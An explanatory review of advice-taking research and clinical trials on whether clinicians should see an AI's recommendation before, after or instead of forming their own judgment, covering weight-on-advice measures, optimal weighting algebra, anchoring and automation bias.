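# Hiding an AI's recommendation from clinicians: what advice-taking research predicts, what trials find, and what it means for oversight

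## Advice-taking experiments and the ways to hide a recommendation

Clinical AI tools produce recommendations, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk estimate or a draft report. Whoever installs one has to decide whether and when the clinician sees its output. In radiology, for example, the company Aidoc released evidence on 30 November 2026 about First Read, an investigational system that interprets medical images and drafts the radiologist's report. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, and that the independent subspecialists who took part did not know which reports had used First Read.

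On one such scan, the software's draft reports a small nodule in the left lung, and the radiologist has not looked yet. If she sees the draft at once, she may catch a nodule she would have missed, or she may sign off on a "nodule" that is really a blood vessel. If the draft stays hidden until she has written down her own reading, there are two opinions to compare, but the process takes longer. The hospital could also show her the draft for only some scans, or never show it and have a colleague resolve her disagreements with the software.

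For three decades, psychologists have studied the related question of how people use advice, mostly from other people. Their best-known finding is that people use good advice too little. They have also found many ways in which advice can lead people astray, which could be a reason to hide an AI's recommendation.

### The judge-advisor system

*Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge-advisor system to study situations in which one person decides and another can only offer an opinion, as when a client consults a lawyer. According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), most research on group decisions had dealt with equal partners, and research on individual decisions had left out interaction with other people. Sniezek and Buckley wanted studies that "represent the social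 aspect of many important decision making situations" (quoted in *Is It Best to Have It All*, Chang, 2014).

Advice-taking experiments have a judge, who makes the decision, and an advisor, who offers an opinion. The judge usually records a first estimate, receives the advice, and then gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. Participants repeat this many times with different questions. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists typical examples, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, the price of a backpack, and a person's weight from a photograph. Questions with numerical answers are judgment tasks. In a choice task, the judge picks one of a few options, which is closer to what a radiologist does when she calls a scan normal or abnormal.

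Often no advisor is present. The judge sees a computer-generated number or an estimate that someone gave in an earlier experiment. Treffenstädt complains that this leaves out half of the relationship, but it makes the procedure easy to apply to software. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) counts an algorithm as a possible advisor, and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes the judge-advisor structure as very similar to that of AI-assisted decision-making.

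Researchers mainly measure three things: how far the judge uses the advice, how accurate the final answer is, and how confident the judge feels. In choice tasks, use of advice is usually the share of decisions in which the final answer matches the advice, a crude measure unless there are many decisions. Judgment tasks allow a finer one, the weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

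A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it outright. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, used this measure with British general practitioners. The doctors read descriptions of hypothetical patients whose symptoms could suggest colorectal cancer, and estimated the risk with advice from QCancer, a validated risk calculator. Suppose a doctor puts the risk at 4%, the calculator puts it at 12%, and the doctor settles on 6%. She has moved two of the eight points, so her weight on advice is 0.25. (The real doctors, on average, weighed the calculator and themselves about equally.)

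The measure has gaps that matter for hiding recommendations. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so it can't capture how agreement affects a judge's confidence. It also requires a first estimate, so when the advice comes first, researchers have to compare groups instead. *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006), for example, compared people who saw an advisor's estimate before making their own with people who saw it afterward. Finally, whether a high weight is good or bad depends on the quality of the advice.

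These experiments also differ from hospital practice. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles, about four fifths of which used laboratory experiments. The typical participant is a student or other layperson who is paid a small amount to decide within minutes, with advice from an anonymous stranger. The review deliberately excluded applied research on medical advice. The finding that advice usually improves accuracy is therefore well supported for estimates of calorie counts and historical dates but still has to be tested with clinicians.

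### Clinical decision support and five designs

Software that advises clinicians is called clinical decision support, and much of it is simple. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists recommended orders, safety alerts, reminders about preventive care and summaries of patient data. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some of this software from the US definition of a medical device, as the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives one condition: the software should enable professionals to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on them. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption and so remains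 a device.

Reviewing the basis of a recommendation is different from judging the case independently, because a clinician who reviews the basis has normally already seen the recommendation. The designs below vary in whether she has a view of her own before she sees it.

| Design | What the clinician sees | Who settles the case |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first order | The recommendation, before she records any judgment | The clinician |
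| Clinician-first order | The recommendation, after she records a judgment | The clinician, who may revise |
| Selective withholding | The recommendation in some cases, according to a rule | The clinician |
| Full withholding with independent combination | No recommendation for the case | A fixed rule or a further person, working from both judgments |
| Private advice | The recommendation, if she is the one reader among several who receives it | The readers together, or whoever reconciles them |

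The clinician-first order is the judge-advisor sequence with software as the advisor. Most of the classic experiments use this order, and their participants always see the advice eventually, so on their own they cannot show what happens when nobody sees it or when everybody sees it at the start. Fewer studies compare seeing advice after making an initial estimate with seeing it first. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, call these orders "independent-then-revise" and "dependent", respectively. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, both led to better decisions than no advice.

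The terms "judge" and "advisor" don't specify whether the clinician or the AI goes first. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation testbed for mental health diagnosis, casts the AI as advisor and the clinician as judge, but the AI makes the first recommendation. The clinician can confirm it with one click but must complete a short attestation to override it. This extra step, added to discourage impulsive changes, favors the AI's recommendation.

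Selective withholding needs a rule for when to show advice, and these rules differ a good deal. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) proposes an algorithm that aims to advise only when the advice is likely to help. In *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), the expert decides first, and the system then estimates how likely she is to accept a contradicting recommendation, given her confidence and its own. If it offers nothing, her first decision stands. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used a much simpler rule and showed the AI's advice only when it differed from the participant's first decision. This rule hid very little, because participants learned it and could infer from an empty screen that the AI agreed with them.

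Full withholding can also mean that the AI's answer is only logged. The patient then gets the clinician's unaided judgment, and the AI can neither help nor harm. If a rule or a colleague combines the two judgments, the AI influences the decision again, even though the first clinician never sees its answer.

Independence can also be lost when the clinician influences the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes a set of instructions that has the AI ask whether the clinician would like to paste in her own assessment before it begins its "independent analysis". If she does, the AI's opinion is no longer independent, and her input can steer it toward accurate or harmful recommendations. People influence human advisors in a similar way. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who think a problem through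 first are more likely to reveal their preliminary conclusion when they ask for advice. A rule that clinicians must form their own opinion before consulting a chatbot would therefore need a second rule about what they may type.

### Reasons to show and reasons to hide

Egocentric discounting means giving one's own opinion more weight than its accuracy relative to the advice warrants. When people estimate numbers, they typically move only about a third of the way towards the advice. Researchers often treat any weight on advice below 0.5 as discounting, but Pálfi and colleagues explain that equal weighting is the best policy when the advisor is drawn at random from the same population as the judge. An AI tool is not drawn from the same population as doctors, so a weight of 0.5 may be far too low if the tool is much more accurate than the doctor, and even 0.3 may be too high if it is much less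 accurate.

Treffenstädt gives two main explanations for discounting. Judges know the reasons behind their own opinion but usually not the advisor's, or they believe their own opinion is better. In either case, a hospital with an accurate tool loses correct answers when clinicians discount its advice. This is a reason to make the recommendation more prominent, to explain it, and perhaps to make it harder to dismiss. However, Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence of discounting in choice tasks, and many diagnoses are choices.

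Anchoring is the pull of a value or answer seen early on the judgment that follows. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) retells the experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%. Unlike the wheel, an AI recommendation usually carries some information, and Collins argues that moving towards it need not be a bias. But Koehler and Beauregard found that advice seen first also shifted what people took to be their own independent estimate, apparently without their noticing. This is a problem for oversight because a radiologist influenced in this way would report that she agrees with the AI, and her agreement would be weaker evidence that the AI is right than it appears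 to be.

Temporarily hiding the recommendation removes this anchor but may replace it with another, because a recorded first judgment also comes early. Some researchers have argued that people discount advice because they anchor on their own first estimate, although Treffenstädt notes that studies comparing the explanations favour the other two. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found that people with a prior opinion used advice less well than people without one.

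Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. Radiologists worry about it, and so do regulators, who worry especially about settings where time is short. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, covers one remedy, a system for screening mammograms that tells the reader how reliable the AI's interpretation is but still shows the recommendation. The machine may not be the only cause, though. In the experiments in *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

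Anchoring and automation bias are reasons to hold a recommendation back, and egocentric discounting is a reason to make it more prominent. One clinician can be subject to all three, dismissing a correct recommendation on a scan she feels sure about and accepting a wrong one on a scan that puzzles her. Her average weight on advice could look sensible, but she lacks discrimination, the ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, which is different from a general readiness to follow them.

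### What the answer depends on

The judge-advisor system is an experimental method and the body of findings from it. Whether those findings favor hiding or showing a particular tool's advice depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the clinician, how much their errors overlap, and how much weight the clinician gives the advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Take 100 scans that each contain a cancer. Alone, the radiologist misses 20 and the AI misses 10. If their misses are unrelated, about 2 scans defeat both of them, so the AI catches 18 cancers that she missed and she catches 8 that it missed. Now she sees the AI's answer after recording her own, and reconsiders only where they disagree. If she switches in half of the disagreements regardless of who is right, she gains 9 cancers and loses 4, and her misses fall from 20 to 15. If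 she has good discrimination and switches in 15 of the 18 but only 2 of the 8, her misses fall to 7, which is better than the AI manages alone. (Scans without cancer need the same accounting for false alarms.)

Suppose instead that the errors overlap completely, so the AI misses only cancers that she misses too. The best she can do is copy the AI and miss 10. Hiding or delaying the AI's recommendation can't recover those 10, because she and the AI both miss them. This overlap is also hard for her to notice. *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?* (Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021) points out that sources with shared errors usually give less accurate advice but agree with each other more.

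Finally, suppose the AI is only as good as the radiologist, and each misses 20 cancers independently of the other. Each then catches 16 cancers that the other missed. If she switches in half of the disagreements, she gains 8 and loses 8. If she switches in a quarter, she gains 4 and loses 4. Collins describes almost this pattern in an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI that the researchers had degraded to roughly the workers' level. Whatever made the workers less likely to follow a wrong recommendation also made them less likely to follow a right one, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Delaying a recommendation could easily have the same effect. If delay only makes clinicians less willing to follow the AI, it will improve accuracy only where the AI is the worse judge.

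## How much weight people give advice, and when seeing it helps

When advice comes as a number, a little algebra shows how much weight a clinician should give it, and at what point she would have done better not to see it. It helps to turn the weight-on-advice formula around, so that it gives the final estimate as a mixture of the judge's first estimate and the advice:

$$\text{final} = (1-w)\times\text{initial} + w\times\text{advice}$$

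For the general practitioner (GP) who went from 4% to 6% after seeing the calculator's 12%, $w$ is 0.25, and the mixture is $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 12 = 6$.

### Gaps in the measure

Because the weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, Pálfi and colleagues left out 215 of their 3,140 responses (7%). Agreement still affected the doctors. They gave a range around each estimate, and the closer the calculator came to their own figure, the more they tended to narrow the range afterwards.

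Small gaps between the first estimate and the advice can also produce extreme weights. If the GP says 10%, the calculator says 11%, and she changes her answer to 13%, her weight on advice is 3. She can also move away from the advice, say from 10% to 8% after seeing 18%, which gives a weight of −0.25. Researchers usually replace values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0. That makes a judge who distrusts the advice look like one who ignored it and, as Bailey and colleagues point out, guarantees that the average is positive. This hardly mattered in the GP study, because the researchers adjusted only 3% of the responses and the doctors moved away from the calculator only nine times.

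*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which compares advice from two kinds of AI and a human expert, avoids the problem by using least squares to fit a single weight to all the rounds. Each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the advice and the first estimate, so a 20-point gap counts a hundred times as much as a 2-point gap. As a check, the study also averages the ratios from each round, after dropping rounds with gaps of less than five points.

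No statistical repair helps when the answer isn't a number. A radiologist who calls a shadow pneumonia, and then sees that the AI calls it heart failure, has no halfway point to move to. (For yes-or-no decisions researchers use a signal-detection model, which comes up later with the rules for combining judgments.)

### The best weight

Take a judge and an advisor who both estimate the same quantity, and assume that neither is biased, so that their errors average out to zero over many cases. Let $s_j$ be the typical size of the judge's error (its standard deviation) and $s_a$ the typical size of the advisor's. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and close to 1 if the two almost always go wrong together. If the judge gives the advice a weight of $w$ in every case, the average squared error of her final estimate is

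$$V(w) = (1-w)^2 s_j^2 + w^2 s_a^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r s_j s_a$$

The first term is what remains of her own error, the second is the error she takes over from the advisor, and the third reflects how far the two errors go together. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes $V$ as small as possible:

$$w^* = \frac{s_j^2 - r s_j s_a}{s_j^2 + s_a^2 - 2 r s_j s_a}$$

Forecasters have used this result for decades. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits Bates and Granger with proposing the "optimal" weights in 1969.

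If the judge never sees the advice, her average squared error is simply $s_j^2$. So the effect of seeing it is the difference

$$V(w) - s_j^2 = D\,w\,(w - 2w^*), \qquad D = s_j^2 + s_a^2 - 2 r s_j s_a$$

$D$ is the average squared gap between the advice and the first estimate, so it is positive unless the two always agree. The difference is therefore negative, meaning the advice helps, exactly when $w$ lies between 0 and $2w^*$. The judge gains most at $w^*$, gains nothing at $2w^*$, and does worse than she would have alone at any higher weight.

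If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, $s_j$ equals $s_a$ and the formula reduces to $w^* = 0.5$, whatever the correlation. This is why 50% counts as the rational weight when students advise students. The best weight is above 0.5 if the advisor is more accurate than the judge, and below 0.5 if less accurate.

*Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky) points out that an advisor can be useful without knowing more than the judge, because averaging their opinions cancels some of the random error in both. If their errors are unrelated and the judge gives the advice a weight of 0.39, seeing it improves accuracy as long as the advisor's typical error is less than about twice the judge's. A judge who always adopts the advice outright gains only if the advisor is more accurate.

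### Two risk calculators

Suppose a clinician's risk estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, an AI's are off by 6, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Then $r s_j s_a$ is 18, and

$$w^* = \frac{100 - 18}{100 + 36 - 36} = 0.82$$

If she gives the AI a weight of 0.39, the average Bailey and colleagues found across advice-taking experiments, her typical error falls from 10 points to about 7.2. At the best weight, it would fall to 5.7. The break-even weight is 1.64, so she would do better than she would alone even if she adopted the AI's figure every time, which is a weight of 1. Hiding this AI would therefore be a mistake, even if the clinician used it badly.

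Now suppose the AI is typically off by 30 points and its errors are unrelated to hers. The best weight is only 0.1 and the break-even weight is 0.2. The same weight of 0.39 raises her typical error from 10 to about 13.2. Even the best weight would only lower it from 10 to 9.5, so the hospital would lose little accuracy by hiding this AI's recommendation.

The table adds two cases in between. The clinician's own typical error is 10 points in every case. The weight of 0.54 is the average the GPs gave their cancer risk calculator.

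| AI's typical error | Correlation | Best weight | Break-even weight | Her error at weight 0.39 | Her error at weight 0.54 | Her error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 9.5 |

With an AI that is typically off by 15 points, a clinician who gives it a weight of 0.39 becomes slightly more accurate, and one who gives it 0.54 becomes less accurate. A training course that persuaded clinicians to trust this tool more could therefore turn it from slightly useful to slightly harmful. If the correlation between the AI's errors and the clinician's were 0.7 rather than 0.3, the best weight would be just below zero and no positive weight would help, because the AI would mostly repeat the clinician's mistakes and add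 some of its own.

A hospital would have to estimate the two error sizes and the correlation from past cases with known outcomes. It would also need clinicians' estimates that the AI hadn't influenced, since the advice would otherwise pull the clinicians' errors towards the AI's. A hospital that has always shown the recommendation first therefore lacks the data to work out whether to keep doing so.

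Correlations are hard to estimate even with plenty of data. According to *Forecast combinations*, Bates and Granger themselves suggested weighting forecasts by past accuracy alone, and later studies with many more forecasts found that methods ignoring correlations did better than methods that tried to account for them. In the 6-point example, ignoring the correlation lowers the weight from 0.82 to 0.74 and raises the clinician's error from 5.7 points to 5.8. Bias is a bigger worry, because if the clinician and the AI both tend to overestimate risk, no compromise between their figures will remove the overestimate.

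### What people do in the laboratory

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) tests the theory well because its judges and advisors were about equally accurate. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again, with their own answer and one drawn at random from a pool of earlier students' answers, and gave a final estimate. They earned a small bonus for every final estimate that was more accurate than average.

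The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27. Since Yaniv knew the right dates, he could calculate the best weight for each question, which averaged 0.44. The students' average error still fell from 56.2 years to 44.8. If they had all given the advice 0.17 more weight, their error would have fallen by only another 3% to 6%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. So the students got most of the benefit by giving the advice about 60% of the best weight.

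The algebra explains why. The average squared error can also be written as

$$V(w) = V(w^*) + D\,(w - w^*)^2$$

so the cost of a wrong weight grows with the square of the mistake, and small mistakes cost little. For two equally accurate people with unrelated errors of 10 points, a weight of 0.27 brings the error down to 7.8, and the best weight brings it down to 7.1.

In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated the advice by moving each student's first estimate 15 to 75 years earlier or later, so that half of the advice pointed towards the right answer and half pointed away from it. Students still gave the advice average weights of 0.23 to 0.38, depending on how far it was from their first estimate and how much they knew. Their average error hardly changed, falling from 65.6 years to 63.4.

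The formula predicts that this advice is nearly useless, because it contains all of the student's own error plus a random shift. That makes $r s_j s_a$ equal to $s_j^2$ and the best weight zero. A clinician who pastes her own assessment into a chatbot before asking for a recommendation could get similar advice.

Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis shows that Yaniv's students were typical. It pools 346 measurements from 129 separate samples in 53 articles, with 17,296 participants. The average weight on advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The judges' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference, but how the experimenters described the advisor did. Judges gave a weight of 0.48 to advisors described as good, 0.37 to those described in neutral terms, and 0.32 to those described as poor.

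These weights are close together, whereas the best weight in the two risk-calculator examples ranged from 0.82 for the accurate AI to 0.1 for the inaccurate one. If the descriptions in these experiments matched reality, people adjusted in the right direction but not nearly enough, and they may have given good advisors too little weight and poor ones too much. Egocentric discounting describes only the first of these errors.

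The meta-analysis doesn't show how large either problem is. Bailey and colleagues could determine how accurate the advice was for only 35% of the measurements, so for most of them we can't tell whether 0.39 was too low. They also found signs of publication bias. Their plot of the studies by size and result was lopsided, as it would be if studies that found low weights had been less likely to be published. A standard correction added eight hypothetical missing studies, all with below-average weights. For advisors described as good, the same kind of correction lowered the average from 0.48 to 0.41. People probably discount advice somewhat more than the published average suggests.

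When judges knew nothing about the advisor's quality, they moved 35% of the way towards the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. A patient's risk of cancer looks more like a stock forecast, so clinicians might discount advice about it less than students discount advice about dates.

### Clinicians' weights

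Pálfi and colleagues recruited 157 GPs and gave each one 20 patient descriptions, in two sessions a day apart. The GPs gave their own estimate, saw a calculator's, and could then revise theirs. Those who wanted to keep their first estimate had to type it in again, so that nobody kept it out of laziness.

Doctors gave the calculator's advice an average weight of 0.54, one of the highest in the literature. Their estimates started an average of 16.5 percentage points from the calculator's and finished 6.4 points away. They moved less when they were surer of their first estimate, as indicated by a narrower range around it. Half of the doctors had also read how researchers built the calculator and how well it performed in a validation study, but this made no clear difference to how far they moved.

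Whether 0.54 is too high or too low depends on what you assume about the calculator. Pálfi and colleagues argue that the best weight was probably close to 1, because the calculator is based on data from 2.5 million patients and the descriptions contained only information it can use. If so, the GPs still discounted the advice heavily. A doctor might know something about a real patient that the calculator does not, and the best weight would then be lower. The patients in the study were hypothetical, so nobody could check either estimate against an outcome.

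The volunteers knew that the study was about algorithms, and may have been unusually open to them. But the researchers suspect that asking for a first estimate made the doctors rely on the calculator less than they would in practice. The blindfold experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel address this issue more directly.

Another trial shows that the weight clinicians give advice also depends on where they think it comes from. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, asked 283 palliative care professionals to estimate the chance that each of five patients would survive the next two weeks. All of them then saw the same advice from a prognostic algorithm. The researchers told half of them that it came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from another clinician. The average weight was 0.44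 in the algorithm group and 0.31 in the clinician group.

The algorithm group had also read that the tool was about as accurate as a doctor or nurse, so they had no obvious reason to prefer its advice to a colleague's. Because the advice was identical, the best weight to give it must have been about the same in both groups. At least one group therefore gave it too much or too little weight, but the trial doesn't show which group did.

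The GPs and the palliative care staff had no time limit. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) added time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The predictions came from a real AI that was very accurate on about half of the images and noticeably wrong on the rest.

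| | Average error without AI (points) | Average error with AI (points) | Average weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 13.6 | 11.7 | 0.48 |
| 10-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 | 0.54 |

The pathologists did better with the AI, and they gave its advice more weight when working against a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the extra weight as a stronger anchoring effect. But the pathologists' own estimates were also worse under the countdown, and people should give advice more weight when their own estimates are less accurate. Relying more on the AI when rushed may therefore have been right. An average weight of about 0.5 isn't evidence of bias unless one also knows how accurate the AI was compared with the pathologists.

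These weights are also harder to interpret than the GPs'. Pathologists who look at the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers even without advice. Rosbach and colleagues also use a version of the measure that divides the size of the change by the sum of the final answer's distances from the first estimate and from the AI's. This keeps the result between 0 and 1 but ignores the direction of the change. A pathologist who first says 20%, then sees the AI's 40% and answers 10%, gets a weight of 0.25 even though she moved away from the AI's estimate.

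A regression in the same study gave the experts' first estimates a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions 0.44. That method has a similar weakness. A pathologist's second reading of the image and the AI's prediction both track the true percentage, so they would tend to agree somewhat even if the pathologist ignored the AI. A group that read the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the 0.44 was real influence, but the study didn't include one.

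### What an average weight hides

Three hypothetical doctors see the same ten patients. For five of the patients, each doctor's first estimate is exactly right and the AI is 10 points off. For the other five, the AI is exactly right and each doctor is 10 points off. The first doctor adopts the AI's figure only when the AI is right, and she makes no error. The second adopts it only when the AI is wrong, and she is 10 points off every time. The third always averages the two figures, and she is always 5 points off. All three have an average weight on advice of 0.5.

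The best-weight formula doesn't distinguish between these doctors either, because it assumes that people give advice the same weight in every case, which they don't. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an analysis by Soll and Larrick, who found that weights cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1. Someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it 30% of the time has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising.

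Adopting advice outright in some cases and ignoring it in others, instead of always moving partway, reduces accuracy if the choice has nothing to do with who is right. With the 6-point AI from the earlier example, a clinician who always moves 30% of the way has a typical error of 7.7 points. One who adopts the AI's figure in a random 30% of cases and ignores it in the rest has a typical error of 9.0. The GPs were often all-or-nothing, ignoring the calculator in 29% of their responses and adopting its figure outright in 27%. They landed near the middle in only 12%. The study can't show whether they chose well, because it had no way to identify cases in which the calculator was wrong.

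Yaniv's artificial advice does let us check whether people can tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice, because he knew which half of it pointed towards the right answer. The more knowledgeable students could, but only slightly. They gave the helpful advice weights between 0.27 and 0.33, depending on its distance from their own estimate, and the unhelpful advice weights between 0.18 and 0.29.

The pathologists seem to have done much better. In the regression, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference would probably have appeared even if they couldn't tell better predictions from worse ones. The AI tends to be closer when a pathologist's first estimate is unusually poor, and a second look at the same image would then usually bring her nearer to the truth, and so nearer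 to the AI. The weight of 0.30 also means that the pathologists didn't manage to ignore the worse predictions, as far as the regression can be trusted.

A smaller average error doesn't guarantee better decisions. Laboratories need at least 25% tumor cells in a sample for direct DNA sequencing, so in practice it matters most whether an estimate falls above or below that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold, having been on the other side two weeks earlier. The AI was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38. (These counts leave out switches away from the AI's side, so they don't give the overall change in correct decisions.) Harmful switches made up about 7% of estimates both with and without the countdown, but the experts' estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without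 it.

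## Whether to form an opinion before seeing advice: laboratory evidence

The GPs, palliative care staff and pathologists all gave their own estimate before seeing any advice. A hospital that adopts the clinician-first order asks its clinicians to do the same, in the hope that forming an opinion first will make them harder to mislead. But it may also make them less likely to benefit from good advice. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, mostly with students and online volunteers, and the results are mixed.

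In a 1995 experiment, Sniezek and Buckley compared judges who chose an answer before hearing from two advisors, judges who heard from the advisors first, and judges who had only the advice to go on. The questions tested general knowledge and had two possible answers. According to Koehler and Beauregard, the judges who heard the advice first were more overconfident than those who chose first. Judges who had little besides the advice could also become overconfident.

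Overconfidence is the gap between how sure people are and how often they are right, so it can grow because confidence rises or because answers get worse. Koehler and Beauregard don't say how much each contributed. They add that the groups are hard to compare because the judges rated their own final answers, which differed from group to group. The experiment is a reason to worry that people who see advice first are overconfident, but as described, it doesn't show which order produces more right answers.

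### Hiding the case instead of the advice

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested whether having an opinion gets in the way of using advice. In their first study, 67 students answered 20 questions about the calories in various foods and earned a small bonus for each answer within 15% of the truth. About half of them knew which food they were estimating. They typed in an estimate, saw five more that the computer had drawn at random from 100 earlier answers, and then gave a final one. The rest were "blindfolded". They saw a letter in place of the food's name, and had nothing to work from but six other people's estimates. (Those six people had known what the food was.)

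The students who knew the food started with an average error of 91.2 calories, and the advice brought it down to 76.2. The blindfolded students' average error was 66.0.

The difference seems to come from how the two groups used the advice. Students who knew the food kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time. Their final answers were on average 27 calories from their own first estimate and about 100 from each of the other five. Blindfolded students' final answers were about equally far from all six estimates. Neither group did as well as a plain average of the six, which was off by about 55 calories. To see how much information the students had wasted, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel averaged random sets of estimates. Averaging just two gave an error of 74.1 calories, slightly lower than the students' error with their own estimate and five others.

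The table shows all three studies. Confidence is the judges' average rating of the chance that their answer was within 15% of the truth.

| Study | Judges who knew the food | Their error | Error with advice only | Error of a plain average | Confidence, knowing the food | Confidence, advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gave an estimate, then saw five others | 76.2 | 66.0 | 55 | 56% | 47% |
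| 2 | Saw six estimates, answered once | 76.0 | 66.1 | 54 | 56% | 48% |
| 3 | Saw five estimates, answered once | 78.2 | 63.9 | 57 | 58% | 44% |

In the first study, judges who knew the food may have done worse because they typed in an estimate or simply because they had an opinion. The second study, with 89 participants, tested this by not asking for an initial estimate. Judges who knew the food saw its name together with the advice and answered once, but their answers were still about 10 calories less accurate than those of the blindfolded judges. Apparently they formed an estimate in their heads anyway and favored advice close to it.

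The two studies also allow a loose comparison, across separate experiments, between the clinician-first order and showing the recommendation along with the case. Judges who knew the food followed something like the clinician-first order in study 1, where their error was 76.2, and saw everything at once in study 2, where it was 76.0. This gives no sign that recording a first estimate made people use the advice any worse than knowing the case already did.

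In the third study, which had 92 participants, the blindfolded judges gave an estimate, then learned the name of the food and could revise. They revised about 80% of the time. Their average error went from 63.9 to 66.2, a difference small enough to be chance, and stayed well below the 78.2 of the judges who had known the food from the start. Learning the name raised their confidence from 44% to 60% without making them more accurate.

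These results do not support hiding an AI's recommendation, because Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel hid the case from the judges and showed them all of the advice. The clinical equivalent is a doctor who reads several reports on a scan without looking at the scan itself. In Study 1, the students who knew the food had the case but no advice when they gave their first estimates, and their error of 91.2 was the largest in the study.

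If anything, the experiments suggest a risk in having clinicians form an opinion before they see the AI's recommendation, because people who already have a view can disregard much of the good advice they get. The problem may be worse when the first view is a choice between options, as many diagnoses are. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which people who first picked one of three options made poorer use of other group members' opinions.

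### When the advice comes first

Showing the advice first also has drawbacks. In Koehler and Beauregard's third experiment, 88 students estimated the years of 100 historical events, with one earlier student's guesses as advice. Half made their own guess, saw the advice, and then gave a final estimate. The other half saw the advice first, then gave the guess they thought they would have made without it, and then a final estimate.

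Students who hadn't seen the advice made guesses that were an average of 172 years from the advisor's. When students who had seen it tried to guess without using it, their guesses were an average of 96 years away. So the advice still moved their guesses closer to the advisor's.

The usual measure of advice-taking, the weight on advice, doesn't capture this pull. Calculated from the guesses that students called their own, it was 0.38 for those who guessed first and 0.32 for those who saw the advice first. The difference isn't statistically significant, but if anything it makes the advice-first students look more independent. Yet their final estimates were closer to the advisor's, 73 years away compared with 108 for the students who guessed first. A hospital that shows radiologists the AI's answer and then asks what they would have said without it could similarly overestimate their independence.

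The students also judged how likely it was that the right year fell within a set range around the advisor's guess. Those who had seen the advice first put the chance at 54.4%, compared with 48.8% for the others, although by then both groups had the same information. Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation, in which a student's guess moves towards the advisor's without the student fully realizing it, and the student then takes the agreement as a sign that the advisor is right. The difference in confidence disappeared once the researchers accounted for how close each student's own guess was to the advisor's.

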